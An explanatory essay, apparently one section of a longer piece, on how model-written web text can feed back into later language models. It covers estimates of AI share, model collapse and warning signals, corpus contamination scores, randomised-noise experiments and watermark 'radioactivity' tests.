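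The model share α in the running example is a fraction of newly added data, so counts of new pages approximate it better than counts of whole snapshots. If 30% of a snapshot's pages are new, and half of those but none of the older pages are AI text, the whole snapshot is 15% AI text. Estimates of 24% and 50% can therefore both be right.

The trends are harder to reconcile. The share Graphite measures has been flat since early 2025, while growth in the share Visokay and colleagues measure has sped up. If AI's share of new pages were constant and pages turned over at a steady rate, its share of all pages would rise more and more slowly. The extra growth may come from pages that are not articles, or from people using models to edit their writing.

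### From a share of pages to a loop gain

Suppose 24% of the text on the web comes from models. The loop gain is 0.24 only if the corpus has the same share of model text, this text responds fully to changes in the developer's model, nobody edits or imitates it, and a = 1. None of these conditions is likely to hold exactly.

Developers filter crawled pages before training on them. In *DeGenTWeb*, 20.7% of recent archived pages passed checks for language, length, duplication and quality, including a quality filter designed for training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages, into FineWeb, a public training corpus based on Common Crawl. A reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept only 3.0% of the maze pages. But a reproduction of a code corpus's filters kept 93.6% of the code from another tool, Poison Fountain, even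 though two-thirds of the audited code had defects.

The share of model text in the corpus depends on what fraction of model text a filter keeps compared with human text. If it keeps 3% of the model text and 20% of the human text, a share of 24% on the web becomes 4.5% in the corpus. If it keeps 94% and 50%, the share becomes 37%.

Removing duplicates can also raise the share of model text. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a corpus of 159.6 million synthetic documents. A standard search for near-duplicates flagged only 1,729 of them. Human web pages, by contrast, often repeat one another. If deduplication removed a quarter of the human text and none of the model text, the model share would rise from 24% to 30%. AI text on the web may be more repetitive than this corpus, whose developers designed it to be varied.

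The counts also don't separate one company's models from another's. If a developer's models wrote a fifth of the AI text, its b would be 0.048 instead of 0.24. The full 24% applies only to a change shared by every company's models. Some of the text also comes from versions no longer in use, so changing today's model would not affect it.

Many pages in the 24% are partly written by people. One collection used by Visokay and colleagues contains 258 texts that people wrote with a model, which typically produced about three-quarters of the words. Pangram's open detector flagged 94% of these texts as AI and Binoculars flagged 34%, so a page can count as AI in one study and human in another. If editors remove half of a model's uses of a word, a 24% share of AI pages gives b = 0.12. Imitation has the opposite effect, because people who copy the model's wording raise b without raising the share of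 pages that a perfect detector would label as AI.

It also matters whether AI text replaces human text or adds to it. Suppose we start with 100 units of human text. Adding 31.6 units of AI text makes the total 24% AI text, and so does replacing 24 units of human text with AI text. Removing all the AI text would leave 100 units of human text in the first case and 76 in the second.

Replacement can also change what the remaining human text is like. In the earlier example, with a = 1, u = 7.6 and an average human rate of 24 uses of a word per million, the corpus settles at 26.4 if model text is simply added. Suppose instead that model text replaces the work of writers who had produced 24% of the text and used the word 40 times per million, while everyone else uses it 19 times. Then w is 0.76 × 19 = 14.4, and the corpus settles at 21.4. The model share and the loop gain are both 0.24 in each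 case, but the word becomes more common when model text is added and less common when it replaces these writers' text.

Finally, we can't infer a from the amount of AI text on the web. If a developer tunes every version of a model to use a word at a fixed rate, then a = 0 and there is no loop for that word, even if all the text on the web is AI-generated.

Changes in word use on the web are no easier to interpret. Bestvater and colleagues studied pages published since ChatGPT's release and found that words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "testament", appeared 25.7 times per 10,000 words in early 2024 and 26.0 times in early 2026. Em dashes rose from 5.3 to 11.2 over the same period. Perhaps developers have trained newer models to avoid the best-known words but not the dashes. An increase in AI text would by itself make em dashes more common, even if no later model ever trained on that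 text.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is a progressive loss of quality or diversity, usually starting with rare content, when models train on the output of earlier models. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reviews the research on it. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated collapse in models trained repeatedly on generated data. The same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that keeping the earlier data and adding the new data to it can stop the error from growing. This fits Borkar's result that a fixed share of outside samples prevents complete collapse.

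New text on the web adds to older text more than it replaces it, so experiments that discard all earlier data show what an extreme loop can do but poorly predict what will happen to models trained on the web.

Accumulating data does not solve every problem. Zhang and Chen study systems that select variables before fitting a model. In one experiment, they started with 71 samples, each with measurements of 4,088 genes, and had each generation of a model produce the labels for the next. Three standard selection methods moved away from the genes they had chosen with real labels. Zhang and Chen prove that keeping old data can prevent this if the combined data still rank the relevant variables high enough. If the ranking has already reversed, a larger sample only makes the wrong choice more certain.

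### Early warning signs

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, proposes detecting collapse before it becomes obvious by monitoring a model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its predictions over possible next words. Zhang trained a small language model on simple stories, then trained each new generation on data that included more and more output from the previous one, until the data was all model text. Zhang treated a fall in entropy to below half its initial value, measured on 2,000 fixed prompts, as the warning sign, and changes in the model's internal representations as a supplementary one.

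Zhang compared this with perplexity, a standard score that is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. Zhang counted collapse as visible when perplexity rose permanently above five times its lowest value so far. In all five runs the alarm came first, typically at generation 4, with visible collapse at generation 6.

The warning is long partly because that definition is strict. When Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a larger model, entropy fell below half at generation 4. By then perplexity had risen to 50, more than double its low of 23, but it did not pass five times that low until generation 7. A developer watching perplexity alone would probably have noticed a problem at generation 4 too.

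Entropy does provide some information beyond perplexity. GPT-2's perplexity was almost the same at generation 1 (25.7) and generation 3 (25.2), but its entropy fell from 3.07 to 2.12. Later generations were also harder to repair. In one series of the small model, Zhang briefly retrained several generations on data that was only 0.5% real. Perplexity ended at 57 for generation 4 and 124 for generation 8. With 10% real data and longer training, perplexity fell below 40 for both.

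But the warning sign can also appear when the model doesn't collapse. In another GPT-2 run, where 10% of the training data was real, entropy fell from 3.48 to 1.69 by generation 2, just under half its starting value, and perplexity rose slightly. Both then improved, and by generation 10 perplexity was 29.7, better than the initial 30.9.

A warning sign is useful only if it rarely appears in healthy systems. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) therefore requires every detector to raise false alarms in 3% to 7% of control cases. Without this rule, a detector can appear to catch more collapses simply because it raises more alarms.

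Mullett looked for signs that disturbances grow, that they persist and that diversity falls. One test compared 16 periods before two stock market crises with 38 control periods. The other replayed the ratings of 40,339 film viewers through a recommender system, with 4,755 of them as controls.

No detector met the requirement in either test. Mullett's own detector never raised an alarm at its main setting. In the market test, a detector based on permutation entropy, a measure of how irregular a series is, went off in 37% of the control periods but only 25% of the periods before trouble. In the recommender test, the detector that came closest went off for 1.4% of the controls and only 11.1% of the viewers whose recommendations later collapsed. It failed because its false-alarm rate was below the permitted range, which doesn't show that it was useless.

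The warning signs were weak in the recommender test. Over the main 50-step window, average differences between the two groups were 0.08 to 0.17 standard deviations. Over 40 steps, the groups differed in the wrong direction on the measure of growing disturbances. Mullett has not yet run the test on language models. Even a detector that met the requirement could mislead a developer if collapse is rare. If one training series in 20 is heading for collapse, and a detector catches every case with a 5% false-positive rate, about half its alarms will be false.

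### Testing the corpus

Another approach is to look for damage in the data before training. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure three properties of a corpus: the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls off from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. Their score is the distance between these measurements and those of clean human text:

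s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here, s is the score, f lists the three measurements, and μ and Σ are their means and covariance matrix in the clean text. Dividing by the covariance avoids counting the same difference twice when two measurements are correlated.

Myakala and colleagues built 36 small corpora with known amounts of contamination. The score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true amount, but vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.97. The contamination consisted of repetitive templates written by hand, which makes it unusually easy to detect from vocabulary. They also tested text from four small language models. When they left any related model out of the scoring panel, a generated document had an 82% to 96% chance of scoring higher than a human one. Each test used only 12 human and 12 generated documents.

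Human text can look contaminated too. With a simple threshold meant to give 5% false positives, the method flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents. Setting the threshold with a separate sample of 100 clean documents from each field lowered the rate to about 4% in all three. Most of the documents in this test also came from templates, so real contracts and medical notes could give different results.

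Even a perfect version of this test would show only that a corpus contains model text. Myakala and colleagues planned to include text from several generations of models trained on each other's output but did not run that part, and they say their results cannot distinguish such text from other synthetic text. A developer who found model text would still not know whether an earlier version of its own model wrote it, or whether the next model would learn anything from it.

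### Loops without symptoms and symptoms without loops

The absence of collapse is not evidence against a loop. In Zhang's experiments with the small model, fixing the share of model text at 27% or 50% prevented collapse in every run, even though each generation still trained on output from the one before.

The effect of a stable loop on diversity can also be small. Suppose human text has a diversity score of 100, each model retains 95% of the diversity of its corpus, and the diversity of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts. (Real measures of diversity do not average so neatly.) A model trained only on human text scores 95. With a model share of 24%, the loop settles at

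0.95 × 76/(1 − 0.95 × 0.24) = 93.5

Feedback accounts for only 1.5 points of the loss. With a model share of 80%, the score would fall to about 79, which would be much easier to notice.

Conversely, a score of 93.5 could come from a model that never trains on model text but retains only 93.5% of its corpus's diversity. A change in fine-tuning might easily have an effect of that size. Fine-tuning can make particular phrases more common, as it apparently did with "a testament to the". Curation can have a similar effect, since adding more contracts to a corpus and removing forum posts may reduce its variety without adding any model text.

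Diversity can fall before there is a feedback loop to cause it. In *Future of AI Models*, Satharasi and Iyengar (2025) measured how similar English Wikipedia articles were to each other in each year from 2013 to 2025, to estimate when model collapse might become a serious threat. They found that similarity rose steadily, but the rise began before the public had access to large language models. They suggest that earlier neural networks for translation and editing were responsible. Feedback from chatbots cannot explain the early rise, and whatever caused it may also explain some of the later rise if it is still present.

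## How can deliberate randomisation detect the loop?

A developer can test for the loop by changing its model's outputs at random and checking whether the next model's outputs reflect those changes. This gives stronger evidence than counts of AI text or signs of collapse, because random changes are unrelated to human habits and other firms' models. If the next model's outputs depend on the changes, the earlier outputs must have affected that model.

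*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) turned this idea into a method for models inside a search engine. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives an example of the problem. A classifier estimates how likely a search query is to be commercial, partly from what advertisers pay per click on its ads. Another team starts using the classifier to fetch more ads for commercial queries. The added competition raises the price per click, so the classifier rates the query as even more commercial the next time it runs.

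### Adding noise to predictions

Let yₜ be the classifier's prediction for one query in period t. Let yₜ₊₁[y] be the prediction it would make in the next period if it had published y, and yₜ₊₁[∅] the prediction it would make if it had published nothing. Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference

yₜ₊₁[yₜ] − yₜ₊₁[∅]

Nobody can observe both terms for the same query and period. Switching the classifier off would reveal the second, but other systems rely on its predictions, and it may not be clear what they should do without them. Wager and colleagues therefore keep it running and publish yₜ + ν, where ν is a small random number drawn separately for each query. If feedback is linear and adds to whatever the prediction would otherwise have been, then

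yₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁[∅] + β(yₜ + ν)

Regressing yₜ₊₁ on yₜ would not give β, because a query that is commercial this week is usually commercial next week anyway. But ν is independent of everything else on the right-hand side, so regressing yₜ₊₁ on ν does:

β̂ = Cov(yₜ₊₁, ν)/Var(ν)

Because the developer draws the noise independently, it can serve as an instrument, as long as it affects the next prediction only through the published one. The classifier must therefore compute its next prediction from fresh data, without reusing the noisy value. Chamandy and colleagues also keep the noise secret from other teams, because if a team could obtain the original prediction and act on it, the regression would miss the resulting feedback.

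### How much noise it takes

For n queries and noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of β̂ is

s/(σ√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the next predictions. Much of that variation is predictable from the current predictions, and subtracting the predictable part first reduces s to the deviation that remains. If the predictions for 100,000 queries have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has one of 0.25, the standard error is 0.025. If the deviation left after subtraction is 0.5, the standard error falls to about 0.006. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 2.8 standard errors at the 5% significance level, so it could detect a slope of about 0.018.

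More noise makes the estimate more precise but the published predictions worse. Suppose the developer wants to use β̂ to subtract the feedback from later predictions. Wager and colleagues show that the expected squared error from doing so is

s²M/(nσ²) + σ²

where M is the average squared prediction. The first term comes from the error in β̂ and the second from the noise itself. The sum is smallest when σ² = s√(M/n). For s = 0.5, M = 4 and n = 100,000, the best σ is only 0.056, and the correction is worth making if β is above 0.04. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly corrections in a system whose predictions kept growing, which needed much more noise. A σ of 0.7 worked well there. With 0.1 the corrections were erratic, and with 1.3 the noise did more harm than it prevented.

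To apply the method to a language model, a developer could treat words as the items. While the model generates text, the developer slightly raises the rates of some words and lowers those of others at random, then measures the next model's word rates with no noise added. The slope of those rates against the original noise estimates the loop gain g. Sampling alone barely moves a word's overall rate, but here the developer chooses how far to move it. With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, about 540 words would be enough to detect a gain of 0.24, and about 13,600 would be enough for a gain of 0.048. The developer must add the noise during generation rather than by fine-tuning, because a successor that starts from the fine-tuned weights would inherit the noise even if no text passed through the corpus.

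An average slope of zero does not rule out feedback. If people imitate half of the words (a slope of 0.2) and avoid the other half because they sound like AI (a slope of −0.2), the average is zero. The developer can check for this by estimating the slope separately for different kinds of words.

### Feedback that is not linear

Feedback often involves thresholds, as when a team fetches extra ads only for queries with a predicted probability above one half. Wager and colleagues therefore replace βy with an unknown function f(y). They first estimate μ(y), the average next prediction for queries whose current prediction is y. The remainder satisfies

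yₜ₊₁ − μ(yₜ) = f(yₜ + ν) − f̄(yₜ) + η

Here f̄(y) is the average of f(y + ν) over the possible values of the noise, and η is variation unrelated to the noise. The trend in the predictions has cancelled out. If f is a weighted sum of known curves, plus a jump at a known point, ordinary least squares gives the weights.

Any constant added to f also cancels. Adding 5 to f adds 5 to both f(yₜ + ν) and f̄(yₜ), so f and f + 5 fit the data equally well. The experiment can therefore measure how feedback varies with the prediction, but not the total amount of feedback. If publishing any prediction raised the next one by 5, the experiment would detect no feedback. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero, which they call a rather arbitrary choice.

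The pilot study used logs from a classifier running in a search engine, but the researchers added the feedback themselves. About half a dozen rules increased some feature of an item by a random amount if that feature was already high and the published prediction was above zero. The researchers used half of the roughly 100,000 data points to fit the classifier and the other half to simulate five periods with noise of 0.1. The rules broke the assumption that feedback is additive, yet the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, including the jump at zero. The pilot thus tested whether the method can recover known feedback under realistic conditions, and it did not discover a natural loop. In separate simulations with 100,000 pairs of predictions and noise of 0.25, the method accurately recovered six feedback functions, including one that represented no feedback.

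### Randomising labels and actions

A simpler experiment works when both predictions and outcomes are yes or no. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign each prediction by a coin flip and compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome occurs with probability p₀ after one prediction and p₁ after the other, and q = p₀ + p₁, they estimate that each group needs

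N = 3.84 × (2q − q²)/(2(p₀ − p₁)²)

cases. With the image tagger's earlier rates of "doctor" tags, 62% and 38%, the formula gives 33 photos per group. If the rates were 51% and 49%, it would give about 4,800. At these sizes the average result only just reaches significance, so the experiment would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also analysed records from a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page at random. Placement affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that tests on random samples of 100,000 records detected it only 52% of the time. Such tests examine only one arrow of the loop, from the model to the data. They also can't be run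 until the outcomes are known, and Gower-Winter and Krempl leave delayed outcomes to future work.

Researchers can also randomise how people respond to a prediction. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, consider a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. As with the hospital alarm discussed earlier, doctors act on its warnings, here by arranging follow-up appointments. If the hospital instead assigns follow-ups at random, the model no longer influences who gets them, and the records show how well it predicts with and without a follow-up. However, some high-risk patients then go without an appointment that a doctor would have arranged.

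Schmitt, who proved that data from before deployment fit any strength of feedback, also proves that randomised actions can reveal it. Suppose the outcome is a linear function of p quantities, one of which is the action, plus noise with standard deviation s. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated coefficients differ from the true ones by at most

(sL/λ)√(2p log(2p/δ)/n)

L is the largest possible length of the vector of quantities, and λ is smaller when one of the quantities varies little or two of them move together. With one feature and one action, each 1 or −1 at random, and with s = 0.5, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.009, about three times the margin of error of an ordinary 95% confidence interval. If the action is only 0.1 or −0.1, λ falls from 1 to 0.01 and the bound rises to 0.67, although the ordinary standard error is only 0.016. The guarantee is therefore of little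 use for the small randomisations a company would prefer.

The result also assumes that feedback is linear and immediate. In financial markets, an order's effect on the price grows roughly with the square root of the order's size. An order 100 times as large has about 10 times the effect, but a straight line fitted to small orders would predict 100 times. Schmitt says the theorem does not cover long-run equilibrium.

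### From small changes to an equilibrium

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested small randomisations on the search engine Bing. An ad appears above the search results only if its score passes a minimum, called a reserve. For five weeks, Bing multiplied the reserves on some pages by a random number that averaged 1 and was usually between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers then used records of 22 million pages to predict the effects of other reserves. For lower reserves, for instance, they gave more weight to pages that happened to have low ones.

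Predictions from the randomised data closely matched a separate test in which Bing lowered the reserves by about 18%. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the search results, but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The predictions were much less certain outside the range covered by the random multipliers.

Bing randomised each page separately, so the experiment could not measure slower reactions. One extra ad on one page hardly affects whether a person keeps using the search engine or how much an advertiser bids. Bottou and colleagues propose to estimate the advertisers' reaction by assuming that each has chosen the most profitable bid. If a slightly higher bid would bring 10 more clicks and cost $15 more in total, a click must be worth $1.50 to that advertiser, because otherwise the advertiser would have changed the bid. They can use many such estimates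 to calculate how all the bids would shift after a small change in the scoring, and how those shifts would affect one another.

To measure how clicks and costs respond to bids, the search engine would have to randomise the bids, but advertisers expect to pay according to what they actually bid. Bottou and colleagues therefore randomise the estimated click probability instead. Each ad's score is its bid times that probability, so changing the probability selects the same ads as changing the bid would, while prices still follow the real bids. The method cannot predict the reactions of advertisers whose ads rarely appear, and Bottou and colleagues had not yet extended it to users.

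For retraining, the corresponding step is to use the measured gain, g, to calculate the long-run effect of a lasting change in the model. This effect is 1/(1 − g) times the direct effect, so errors in g matter more when feedback is strong. An estimate of 0.24 ± 0.02 gives a multiplier between 1.28 and 1.35, while 0.9 ± 0.02 gives one between 8.3 and 12.5.

### What changes when the model is retrained

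In the method of Wager and colleagues, the classifier's weights stay fixed and only its input data change. Chamandy and colleagues explain that the classifier is rarely if ever retrained, because that would require new hand-labelled examples. Noise on one query therefore affects the next prediction for that query and, at least in the model they analyse, no other. Retraining a language model changes parameters that it uses for every word, so if its corpus contains more of one formal word, it may start using other formal words more as well.

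Noise drawn separately for each word misses most of this shared effect. Suppose words come in groups of 100 with a similar style. Raising one word's rate by 1 directly raises that word's rate in the next model by 0.04, and raising the group's average rate by 1 adds another 0.20 to every word in the group. A change in style that raises every word's rate by 1 therefore has a gain of 0.24. But raising a single word's rate by 1 raises the group's average by only 0.01, so the regression gives 0.04 + 0.20/100 = 0.042, less than a fifth of the loop's actual strength.

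Ordinary A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a system, have a related problem when both versions learn from the same data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* describes this problem for two recommendation algorithms. If one promotes long videos, the shared data contains more viewing of long videos, which changes what the other recommends.

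Comparing users randomly assigned to two versions of a model can't detect the loop if both versions have the same successor. Suppose a random half of a chatbot's users get a version that uses some word more often. If text from both halves enters one corpus and trains one new model, both groups then get that model, so its use of the word doesn't differ between them, however strong the loop is.

Retraining is also slow. Search predictions may change within a week, but a language model's text can take months to reach a successor, and some of it arrives only in later rounds. If a gain of 0.24 consists of 0.10 in the next model and 0.14 in the one after, regressing the next model on the noise gives only 0.10. The developer can measure both parts by drawing new noise for every version and regressing each later model on each earlier version's noise separately. If the developer reuses the same noise,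 its effects accumulate from round to round, and the slope approaches g/(1 − g), where g is the gain. For a gain of 0.24, this is 0.32.

Other firms' models can also learn from the noisy text and pass the changes on. The noise is still random, so the estimate remains valid, but it now covers every route back to the developer's model. This can be an advantage. In the earlier example of four firms, each firm's model wrote a fifth of a shared corpus and exaggerated what it learned by a factor of 1.3. If one firm raises a word's rate by 1 in a single version, its later models change as follows:

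| | Next model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this firm's model learns from the corpus | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| All four models learn from it | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The first successor looks the same in both cases. The firm would have to follow the noise for another round to find that the shared loop is unstable.

### Randomising whole groups

If words affect one another within groups, the developer can give every word in a group the same noise. In the example with groups of 100, the regression then estimates the full gain of 0.24. The estimate is less precise, however, because 100,000 words form only 1,000 groups, and words in a group also tend to change together for other reasons. If the remaining deviations of two words in a group have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 0.006 to 0.029, and the smallest gain the experiment can reliably detect rises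 from 0.018 to about 0.08.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same trade-off for groups of users. The aim is to preserve each algorithm's effect on its own training data and remove its effect on the other's. Suppose data from a new algorithm would eventually raise engagement by 10 points more than data from the old one, whichever algorithm was trained on them. An ordinary test with shared data misses the whole difference, because both algorithms benefit equally. If the company randomises groups of similar users, and 20% of what an algorithm learns about a user comes from other groups, the test misses about 2 points. If it instead randomises individual users and trains each algorithm only on its own half of the data, the test misses 5 points, because each algorithm has half as much data.

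Brennan and colleagues' evidence from a real recommender system suggests that such leaks occur. The company promoted recent content to users in some countries, which made up a quarter of the experiment, but not in the others. Among the untreated countries, those whose users shared more interests with treated countries also began to watch or read more of the recent content. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous, since similar countries might have changed together anyway.

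A language-model developer could randomise by language, region or topic, leaving some groups unchanged. Suppose it raises a word's rate by 10 in ten languages and leaves ten others alone. If the changes that would have occurred anyway in the next model's rates vary between languages with a standard deviation of 3, the experiment can reliably detect only gains of about 0.4 or more. There are more topics than languages, but a change in one topic is more likely to affect the others. If a change made only in cooking answers has 30% as much effect on the next model's gardening answers, comparing the two topics gives an estimate of 0.17 when the gain within cooking is 0.24.

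### Training separate successors

A change that affects everything a model writes, such as a warmer tone, leaves no unaffected words or topics for comparison. The developer then has to serve two versions to different users and train a successor to each version only on data from its own users. This is feasible for chat logs and recommendations, because the developer knows which version produced each record. It is harder on the open web, where text from both versions ends up on the same pages and people who use one version read text from the other.

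Parallel runs require many training runs because each pair provides only one comparison. If the two versions' rates for a word differ by 10 and the gain is 0.24, their successors' rates should differ by 2.4. If chance in training changes each successor's rate by about 2, the difference between two successors varies by about 2.8, and an 80% chance of detecting the loop takes about 11 pairs, or 22 training runs. Small models would make this many runs practical, but their gain may differ from that of the model the developer cares about. Splitting the data also gives each successor less training data, which can change a.

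*BAFF* (2026) describes a week-long experiment in online advertising, where models retrain on data only days old. The experiment measures how much shared training data distorts a comparison between models. One model first handles all traffic for two days, until its training data contain no logs from other models. Two models then share the traffic for two days to produce mixed data. Finally, five models that no longer learn each receive a fifth of the traffic for three days. The company limited the experiment to a week to reduce the risk to its business. A language-model developer could not clear its training data in the same way, because web pages written by earlier models stay online.

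Reweighting can partly avoid this drawback. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) trains both algorithms on the pooled data, but weights each record using another model's estimate of how likely it is to have come from each group. Each algorithm can then learn from records that it might have produced itself. Brennan and colleagues note that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice. For web text, the developer would first have to work out which pages contain its model's writing.

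## Can a model's text be traced into the next model?

A watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in its model's output to recognise the text later. It lets the developer find at least some of the pages on the open web that its model wrote. It can also show whether a later model learned from those pages, because training on watermarked text sometimes leaves a faint copy of the pattern in the later model's predictions. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this trace radioactivity.

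The Google translation watermark was an attempt to weaken the loop. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, trace the first watermarks for machine-generated text to a 2011 method that Google Translate presumably used. Filtering watermarked text out of the corpus lowers b. A developer who leaves it in can use the watermark to study the loop instead.

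### Green lists and a secret key

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. In the main scheme Sander and colleagues tested, software combines the previous two tokens with a secret number (the key) and uses the result to pick a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's weight in the draw by e^δ.

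With δ = 3, a green token's weight rises about twentyfold. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely after "cold and", and only "grey" is on the green list. The model then writes "grey" about 95% of the time. The green list changes with the preceding pair of tokens, so the watermark may favour "overcast" elsewhere. It therefore makes no word much more common overall, and readers don't notice it. Anyone with the key can rebuild the list at each position and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 100 tokens has about 50 green ones, and fewer than one such text in 500 has 65 or more.

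Anthropic and several other large developers are adding watermarks to their models' text to comply with the EU AI Act, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which uses the key and the preceding words instead of an ordinary random number to choose between suitable words, without adding anything to their scores. The watermark is sparse wherever only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* or in most code.

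### Why the key works as an experiment

The developer draws the key at random and keeps it secret, so the key, like the noise in the previous section, is unrelated to everything in w and u. A model that has never learned from the marked text, directly or through another model, has no information about which tokens the key favours after a given pair. Averaged over all possible keys, it picks green tokens exactly as often as chance predicts. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in its own test, a model's text can depend on the key only through training on the marked text.

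As with that noise, the software must add the watermark during generation, so that a successor cannot inherit it through the weights. The developer must also switch off the successor's watermark during the test or give it a different key.

Outsiders usually can't run the test. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of Claude, could use only prompts and responses, because Anthropic had not disclosed the watermark's settings and the auditors had no access to its detection service.

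### The radioactivity test

The obvious approach is to run the ordinary watermark detector on the later model's output, but this works badly. The green list after one pair of tokens says nothing about the list after another, so a model can learn the key's preferences only for pairs that occurred in the marked text it trained on. Most positions in a new text carry no trace. Sander and colleagues therefore look where a trace is likely:

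1. Take marked text from the first model, on subjects similar to those in the later model's training data.
2. Feed this text to the later model and record, at each position, which token it considers most likely to come next.
3. Use the key to check whether that token is green, given the two tokens before it.
4. Skip any combination of two tokens and a prediction that has already been counted, and any position where the same two tokens appeared earlier in the text the model is reading.
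5. Compare the number of green predictions with the number expected by chance.

The fourth step, deduplication, prevents two kinds of false alarm. If the last word of "as well as" happens to be green and the model predicts it 1,000 times, counting every prediction would treat one chance result as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Models also copy phrases from their input, which here contains many green tokens, so even a model that never trained on marked text would predict them unusually often.

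Sander and colleagues checked this with models that had not been trained on marked text, for which the p-value should average 0.5. When they removed only repeated combinations, it averaged 0.053. When they scored text that the models wrote in reply to marked prompts, it fell below 10⁻³⁰, a strong false positive. When they also skipped phrases from the context, the averages rose to 0.46 and 0.42.

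After deduplication, each prediction of an unexposed model is like a separate toss of a coin that lands green with probability γ, the green share of the vocabulary. The number of green predictions S among N then follows a binomial distribution, and for large N

z = (S − γN)/√(γ(1 − γ)N)

is close to a standard normal variable. If γ = ½ and the model picks green tokens with probability ½ + s, the expected value of z is 2s√N.

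Suppose training has raised the green share from 0.5 to 0.505. Reaching z = 5 requires √N = 5/(2 × 0.005) = 500, so N = 250,000 distinct predictions. About 126,250 of them would be green, compared with 125,000 expected by chance and a standard deviation of 250. A z of 5 or more occurs by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. A shift half as large would require a million predictions to reach the same z.

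### How much marked text is enough

In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had a chat model with 7 billion parameters write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in total. They then fine-tuned another model of the same size on mixtures of marked and unmarked text, with three passes through the data. The result depended on what the tester could see:

| Access to the later model | Tester has the marked training text | Tester has only similar text |
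|---|---|---|
| Full predictions | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Generated text only | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

A developer testing the successor to its own model can see the successor's full predictions. For web text, the developer's knowledge of the training data lies between the two columns, because it may have a record of everything the earlier model wrote but not know which small part reached the corpus. With 5% of the training data marked, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when only 0.1% of the tester's marked text had been used in training, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% had been.

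A watermark's trace in the next model appears mainly in text that shares token sequences with the watermarked training data. When Sander and colleagues trained a model on watermarked English text, the p-value for detecting the watermark was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages, which share few token sequences with English. Detection also depends on the watermark's design. In another test, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list (the tokens the watermark favors) depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 10⁻¹·⁴ with four, because longer sequences recur less often.

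The test detects a watermark much more easily after fine-tuning on a small dataset than after pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge corpus. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) applied the test to pretraining in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*. They reworded questions from several standard language-model exams so that the text carried a watermark, then mixed them into the 10 billion tokens used to train models with a billion parameters. For one set of science questions, the p-value was 10⁻³ after 4 passes through the marked questions, about 10⁻⁵·⁵ after 8, and below 10⁻¹² after 16. After 16 passes, 53% of about 47,000 scored predictions were green. The formula above then gives z = 13, which matches the reported p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

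*STAMP Your Content* (2025) later used a weaker watermark and four copies of each question in a corpus of 2 billion tokens. The radioactivity test did not detect the questions, with p-values of 0.61 and 0.13, but the paper's own test did.

In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) inserted marked documents about invented events into training runs of about 10.5 billion tokens. One pass through the documents, or 0.005% of the tokens, left no detectable trace. Only models trained from scratch with 8 or 16 passes were clearly distinguishable from models trained on unmarked versions. The trace was weaker when training started from an existing model.

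These pretraining tests all repeat a small set of documents many times, unlike model text on the web. Most web pages enter a corpus once or a few times, but an enormous number of them may carry the same key. If 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus carried one key, 100 billion tokens would be marked, and common pairs of tokens would recur among them millions of times. A trace might then be easier to find than the results for 0.005% suggest. It might also be harder, because the model learns ordinary token preferences from the unmarked text, which contains the same pairs even more often.

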